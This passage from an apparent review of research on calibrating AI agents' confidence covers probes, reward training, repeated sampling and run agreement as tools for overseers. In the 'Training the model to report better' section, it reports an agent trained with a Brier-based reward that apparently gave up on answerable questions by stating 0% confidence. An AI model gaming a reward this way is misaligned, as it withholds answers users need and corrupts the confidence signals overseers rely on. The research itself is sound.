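The researchers also trained a general version on seven question sets and tested it on GAIA, a set of harder tasks that require planning and tools. It had a better ECE than a predictor trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142). Their description of it as a possible "universal reliability layer" for agents seems premature, because the predictor trained on GAIA had the better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) and the general version's Brier score of 0.245 is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

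HTC needs only 100 to 400 labeled runs, and with that amount of data it was steadier than the neural networks the researchers tried. But it needs token probabilities from every step, so it can't be used with many newer commercial models.

### Reading internal states

Mammen and colleagues instead looked at the model's internal activity as an agent chose its actions. Their probe takes the activity at the end of each action, averages it over the run, compresses the result to 64 numbers and predicts success with a logistic model. They then correct the output with Platt scaling. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder (14B and 7B) and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on command-line, database and Python tasks of at most ten turns.

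The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and averaged 0.76. HTC averaged 0.70 on the same runs, and recalibrated token probabilities averaged 0.55. The probe beat HTC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. HTC's statistics include run length, so the probe's lead probably isn't due only to failed runs being longer.

ECE would have been misleading here. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on Python tasks, recalibrated token probabilities had a lower ECE than the probe (0.021 against 0.028), but their AUROC was only 0.555, against the probe's 0.711.

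The researchers estimate that the probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds to run, and they suggest using it to stop an agent before it carries out a bad action. Their experiment doesn't test that use, because the probe averaged over all the actions in a finished run. They also trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on command-line work would detect a failing database query, let alone a wrong answer in a conversation.

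### Training the model to report better

Developers can also train the model to state a better number in the first place. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan and colleagues rewarded search agents for well-calibrated confidence as well as correct answers. The table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
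| Accuracy minus the Brier score | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Accuracy minus a third of the Brier score | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

Subtracting the full Brier score from the reward made the agent's stated confidence very accurate but its answers much worse. Under this reward, a wrong answer given with 0% confidence carries no penalty, so an agent in doubt can safely give up. The published figures fit an agent that states only 0% or 100%. Such an agent would state 100% on about 31% of the questions and get 71% of those right, and state 0% on the rest and get them all wrong. The trained agent had apparently given up on many questions it could have answered.

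The researchers' own reward closes this loophole. For a stated confidence $q$, it is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive numbers that set how much confidence matters. A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so giving up never pays as well as being right. Accuracy recovered, but the agent was still badly overconfident.

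The agents had trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and the researchers then tested them with live web search. In that test, the separated reward raised AUROC from 0.659 to 0.823 for Qwen2.5-3B but lowered it from 0.825 to 0.765 for Qwen3-4B, compared with training for accuracy alone. For code tools, the researchers trained a new agent instead of testing the search agent. Its ECE on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 0.692 to a still very poor 0.573.

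Wang, Luo and colleagues, who found that reasoning models almost never state low confidence, added a training stage before the reward-based training. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, a right solution gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. They then used equal numbers of examples for each target so that the training covered the whole scale.

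With this extra stage, Qwen3-8B's average ECE on eight sets of mathematics problems fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and its AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. On eight sets of other questions, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.713. The reward alone had already improved AUROC on these tests, from 0.719 to 0.824 in mathematics, even though AUROC had not risen during training. The method worked with word labels, whole numbers from 0 to 9 and probabilities, but the researchers trained a separate model for each. They didn't test whether a model trained on one scale reports confidence well on another.

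An agent has to predict an outcome that may be dozens of steps away. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara had Qwen2.5-7B state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks and rewarded each estimate according to whether the attempt eventually succeeded. Four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

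Hathidara acknowledges that much of the ECE gain comes from lower average confidence. Mean confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The AUROC gain is better evidence that the agent had learned something, as is the rise in the success rate among its most confident tenth of early steps, from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

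The agent had mainly learned to recognize hard tasks, and none of the four versions met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance for telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A separate agent trained on text adventure games did improve at this in its first few steps. But that agent was newly trained in that setting, so its improvement doesn't show whether the household agent's skill transfers. Training on a simulated shopping site was inconclusive because the agents rarely succeeded.

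### The cost and limits of repeated sampling

Repeated sampling needs no training or access to the model's internals, and it tends to rank answers better than a single stated confidence does. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the share of five samples that agreed had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.641 for stated confidence. Its calibration was only slightly better, with an ECE of 0.296 against 0.311.

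More samples don't help when a model is consistently wrong. According to *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agreement among independent runs approaches, as their number grows,

$$s^*(x) = \max_a \Pr[f(x) = a],$$

the probability that the agent $f$ gives its favorite answer $a$ to task $x$. Nothing in this formula refers to the right answer, so a hundred samples only measure the agreement more precisely than ten do.

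Repeated sampling takes far longer for an agent than for a trivia question because each sample is a whole run. Ten attempts at a four-hour task use forty hours of agent time. The runs also have to be independent, and if the agent edits a shared database, the second run starts from a different state than the first. Some actions, such as sending a refund, shouldn't happen ten times, so the overseer needs a separate copy of the environment for each run. Comparing the results is harder too, because two patches can look different and both work.

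*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains a confidence estimate without labelled answers, using agreement among a model's own answers instead. When the researchers trained the estimate in one language and tested it in another, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A variant based on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when they trained it on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another, so this kind of correction can also depend on its training data.

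### Agreement among agent runs

Studies of repeated agent runs find that agreement between runs is useful on some tasks and misleading on others. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tested four models on 200 tasks each. With ten runs per task, the error rate among accepted tasks fell steadily as the researchers required more agreement to accept a task.

When there is no short final answer to compare, repeated runs can be compared by their actions. *GraphACM* (2026) merges runs wherever they reach the same situation and measures how often the agent makes the same choice there. In one household task, agreement was 0.44 at the start and 0.80 once the agent had reached a particular countertop, so most of the variation came from exploring. Over ten runs per task, tasks with more consistent actions also had higher success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.80–0.83 in household tasks, 0.57–0.74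 in tasks that use apps, and only 0.25–0.40 in online shopping. Some shopping tasks that the agents never solved had highly consistent actions.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) examined such failures in simulated customer service. On one measure of agreement, pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 and pairs of failed runs scored 0.40, which is lower but still far from random. For Qwen2.5-7B on airline tasks, agreement predicted success worse than chance (AUROC below 0.5), because the agent often repeated the same unsuccessful behavior. It never solved 31 of the 50 tasks and consistently solved only one. Agreement is therefore least trustworthy for a weak agent on hard tasks, which is where an overseer most needs a warning.

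### Teaching a model its sampled confidence

If sampling takes too much compute during use, a developer could do it beforehand and train the model to state the result. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target according to how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Setting these targets requires an answer key, unlike sampled confidence, which is based on how many answers match each other.

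Cacioli's preregistered experiment failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. As planned, he had kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%. The model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from, so it continued to state high confidence nearly every time.

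In an unplanned follow-up, he trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model, trained with the same targets shuffled among the questions, reached only 0.501, so the improvement didn't come just from practicing the format. But the trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, for an ECE of about 0.18. Replacing the two numbers with 22% and 77% would fix the calibration on these questions without changing the ranking. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%, so the training had changed the answers as well as the confidence.

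The trained model needed one pass instead of ten, and its stated confidence ranked answers better than a measure of uncertainty in the first word of its reply, which had an AUROC of 0.701. A probe of the original model's internal activity did better still, with an AUROC of up to 0.837, so that activity contained more information about the model's errors than the trained version's stated confidence did.
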